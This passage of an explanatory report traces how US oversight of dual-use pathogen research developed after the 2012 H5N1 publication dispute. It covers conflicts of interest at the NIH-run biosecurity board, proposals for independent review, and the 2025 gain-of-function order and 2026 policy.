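It is also unclear how much weight the precedent could have carried. The general rule in the board's findings made exceptions to open publication only for misuse, which does not ordinarily include an accident in a well-meaning laboratory. When the majority discussed safety, it looked mostly at the two original laboratories, but publication would matter more for other laboratories, which might repeat or extend the experiments with less care. Inglesby expected the risk of accidents to rise as more scientists took up the work.

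The board came closest to addressing this problem when it recommended that qualified professionals review the biosafety regulations, in case viruses with greatly altered properties needed different rules. Inglesby told the hearing that, as he understood it, Britain and Canada had already decided to allow such work only at the highest level of containment. The board advised publication without waiting for the review.

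## What later events showed, 2012 to 2026

### Publication and the next result

Nature published the Kawaoka paper in early May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's paper was delayed because the Dutch government wanted an export license for the manuscript, as Murdock and Koepsell (2014) noted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

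It is hard to tell from later events who was right about the danger. The dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. Years without a known attack would be only weak evidence against them, because a paper can make an attack easier even if no one wants to carry one out.

Osterholm expected Fouchier's next manuscript, on a further result, to come before the board and raise all the same problems. The board's web page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, gives no sign that it did. The page lists a meeting in November 2012 and then nothing until October 2014, and the later assignments it describes all concern policy, not particular papers. But it also omits the closed meeting of March 2012, so the board could have held another closed review that the page does not list. These records also do not show whether Fouchier published the result.

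Fouchier became less dependent on NIH. Murdock and Koepsell report that he said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with money from the European Union. HHS could still have asked the board for advice on one of his papers, and an American journal might have followed it. But rules attached to US grants would not have applied to work that the US government did not fund.

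There was already some evidence for Osterholm's view that the board was putting off a hard decision. The first two papers that NIH sent it, in 2005, were about efforts to resurrect the Spanish flu virus, and the board recommended publishing them in full. Keim told Nature, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that he wished the board had taken more time over them, because they raised many of the same issues as the H5N1 papers. He had "some regrets" about the advice, given what it would have meant for policy. In 2007 the board recommended that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication. The government largely ignored this, as scientists were resisting cumbersome new practices. The board still had no such system when it had to decide on the H5N1 papers in 2012.

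### A board run by the funding agency

After the quarrel over speakers died down, critics still objected that NIH had paid for the research, ran the board that reviewed it and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale had admitted thinking about the risk of antagonizing NIH, and Fauci had dismissed the idea of retaliation. Neither remark does much to answer the objection, since members could worry about their grants even if nobody at NIH would have punished them.

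The votes offer some evidence that members could resist the pressure. In November all of them opposed full publication of work that NIH had funded. In March six still opposed it for Fouchier's paper, including Osterholm, whose influenza center had NIH support. The votes cannot show whether worries about funding affected any of the members who changed their minds. Imperiale had worried about pressure to publish, and he said his conscience also favored publishing both papers. When conscience and pressure favor the same vote, it is probably hardest for anyone, including the voter, to judge whether the pressure had an effect.

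NIH's interests were also less clear than the objection implies. Ehrlich argued that a funding agency has a stake in promoting the communication of research it thought important enough to pay for. Murdock and Koepsell instead described the agency and the scientist as parties to a contract whose interests only partly overlapped. Both wanted to prepare for a pandemic, but Fouchier gained professionally from publishing in a prestigious journal, while the government had to answer for the consequences. In their view, NIH could have avoided some of the trouble by examining the proposed methods more thoroughly or by requiring Fouchier to be more explicit about the possible results.

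These accounts fit different stages of the affair. In December 2011 NIH announced the advice to redact, which an agency set on publishing everything would be unlikely to do. By March it had an impractical policy and good reason to want the matter over. An agency has a conflict of interest if it cares how the review comes out, as NIH clearly did, even if it doesn't consistently prefer publication.

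Keim, who had criticized the new DURC policy for not requiring disinterested reviewers, thought such decisions should be made "in the open with input from different segments of our society". His proposal went further than adding a skeptical virologist to the list of speakers, and was closer to Peter Sandman's argument after the Geneva meeting that society should decide how much risk is acceptable.

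### Ehrlich's proposal

In 2014 Ehrlich, who had voted with Osterholm, proposed replacing the board with a commission on dual-use research, which the president would create by executive order. The commission would have its own staff and budget, separate from any federal department, and could call its own meetings and set its own agenda. Its members would have access to security information and could call in experts from outside government. An agency that had funded the research under discussion could take only a limited part.

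Most of this addresses a problem that arose, or that Osterholm said arose, in March 2012. If the commission set its own agenda, nobody could accuse the funder of choosing the speakers. Members with access to security information might not have had to accept a classified briefing without checking it, though Ehrlich did not say how much of the underlying intelligence they would see.

Ehrlich also wanted review to start much earlier. Agencies would need staff who could recognize dual-use problems in a proposal, and researchers would have to attest that they had checked for them at the outset and at every later review by the funder. Each institution would need a plan for communicating unexpected results. The commission would advise agencies on funding, answer institutions' questions and be available to journal editors, who had by default been deciding what to print. She did not expect the workload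 to be heavy, since very little research raises such concerns.

Agencies would have nominated some of the commission's voting members, so it would not have been wholly independent of them. A later president could also have abolished it if it rested only on an executive order. Ehrlich did not settle whether agencies should have to follow its guidance, perhaps with a right of appeal to a cabinet secretary or the National Security Council, or how anyone would enforce compliance. If agencies were free to ignore the guidance, the commission could have run a fairer meeting than NIH did, but it would have had no more power over the result than the board had.

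### Review moves above the funding agency

The government never created Ehrlich's commission, but it changed who reviewed the riskiest proposals. Under the March 2012 policy, the agency considering a grant also weighed the project's risks and benefits. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) points out that this policy would have caught the two H5N1 studies at the proposal stage if it had existed then. But NIH would have been assessing its own prospective grants.

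A framework issued in February 2013 moved the final review of certain H5N1 proposals to HHS. Epstein writes that the higher level of review was meant to provide "some measure of independence" and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. NIH could not fund a project that HHS rejected, but it could still decline one that HHS approved. This was a real check but a limited one, because HHS is NIH's parent department and had its own flu research program. NIH had also drafted the framework and sought comments on it from flu researchers at a workshop in December 2012.

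The framework also indirectly addressed how to handle the next sensitive manuscript. To qualify for funding, researchers had to expect to share their results broadly. The government had failed to build a system for giving sensitive findings to selected readers, and it would now decline to fund H5N1 work of this kind if the findings seemed likely to need such a system. If reviewers can predict what an experiment will find, a board doesn't have to choose between full publication and suppression. An unexpected result would still force that choice, as in March 2012.

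Flu researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, a year after announcing it. They had originally planned to stop for 60 days. They decided for themselves that enough countries had met the conditions for resuming. Murdock and Koepsell write that scientists with NIH grants had to wait for the new funding rules.

Laboratory accidents, which Osterholm had raised through the example of the 1977 flu, affected policy more than his criticism of the meeting did. In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported several lapses, including the accidental contamination of a milder bird flu culture with H5N1. None involved viruses that scientists had altered to make them more dangerous. Even so, they showed that leading government laboratories made mistakes, and in October the White House paused federal funding for selected experiments expected to make influenza, SARS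 or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. One group of scientists had called for an objective assessment of the risks before such work went on. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its results were often too unpredictable for anyone to weigh the risks and benefits accurately.

The pause applied to every federal agency, so a researcher whom HHS turned down could not turn to another agency instead. The government asked the board how to oversee such research in future, and the board delivered its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance for departmental reviews in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework that December. Both covered a wider range of potential pandemic pathogens than the 2013 rules but kept a review above the funding agency.

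The board then helped review those rules too. The minutes of its 28 February 2022 meeting (NSABB 2022) include a new charge from the government. One assignment listed on the board's web page was to judge how well the DURC policies worked for publishing and communicating sensitive methods and results, the subject on which it had failed ten years earlier. The board published a report in March 2023, and the government issued a combined policy in May 2024. According to Epstein, that policy, like its predecessors, required high-level review but covered only government-funded research.

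### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

An executive order in May 2025 started the process of replacing the 2024 policy and suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work. This is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could seriously damage society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices that the agency issued to carry out the order. The second, issued in June 2025, covers terminating or suspending such projects.

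The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, was issued on 20 July 2026 and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definition of that research includes making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects, so the ban would probably cover experiments like the two from 2012. Osterholm supported the research and had not asked for a funding ban.

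For projects that only might meet the definition, the policy comes closer than any earlier one to what Keim and Ehrlich wanted. Federal agencies must set up a single "independent third-party review body" to examine proposals before the agencies award any money. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations every year. Research institutions must also have their own review panels of at least five people with no stake in the work.

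Several features limit that independence. The funding agencies establish the central body, and government officials can sit on it. The policy does not define a conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether an NIH official, or a scientist with an unrelated NIH grant, could serve. The body makes a recommendation to the agency, whereas the departmental review of 2013 could block a grant. The process still begins with the scientist seeking the money, who must state in writing whether the project might be dangerous. The body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger, and a false statement can make an institution ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

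The policy offers much less to journals that receive a worrying manuscript. It suggests that publications "should consider" review procedures for such papers, and that editors could apply stricter scrutiny than usual. A project's safety plan can include warning publishers before submission. But the policy creates no system for sharing the sensitive parts of a paper with approved readers, something both sides of the board had called urgent in 2012.

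The ban has drawn objections from scientists. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the broad categories would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. (Osterholm still directs the center that published the article.)

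The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body, and it is unclear whether they did. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance.

### The board in 2026

Congress kept the board under NIH in December 2022, when it first established the board by statute. The law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, requires the HHS secretary to set up the board "acting through the Director of NIH". Under the board's 2024 charter, an NIH employee calls or approves its meetings and prepares and approves their agendas, as in 2012. The head of the NIH institute that funded the Fouchier and Kawaoka studies still has a nonvoting seat.

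The charter estimates that the board needs a fifth of one staff member's time each year, costing about $44,000, plus about $147,000 for everything else. With so little support of its own, a board would struggle to look for witnesses or test an agency's claims, even if NIH gave it complete control of the agenda.

HHS named Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University as the board's chair in January 2025 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025, *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair*). By September 2026 the board's page listed only five voting members, compared with 22 when the H5N1 manuscripts arrived. None of the members who spoke publicly about the 2012 dispute was among them. The most recent meeting listed on the page was in November 2024, although the charter calls for about three a year.

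The same page still showed the charter filed in April 2024, which was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The law still requires a board, so an expired charter would not abolish it. But the board's current assignment was to advise on the risks of computational research under the 2024 policy, which the government had replaced in July.
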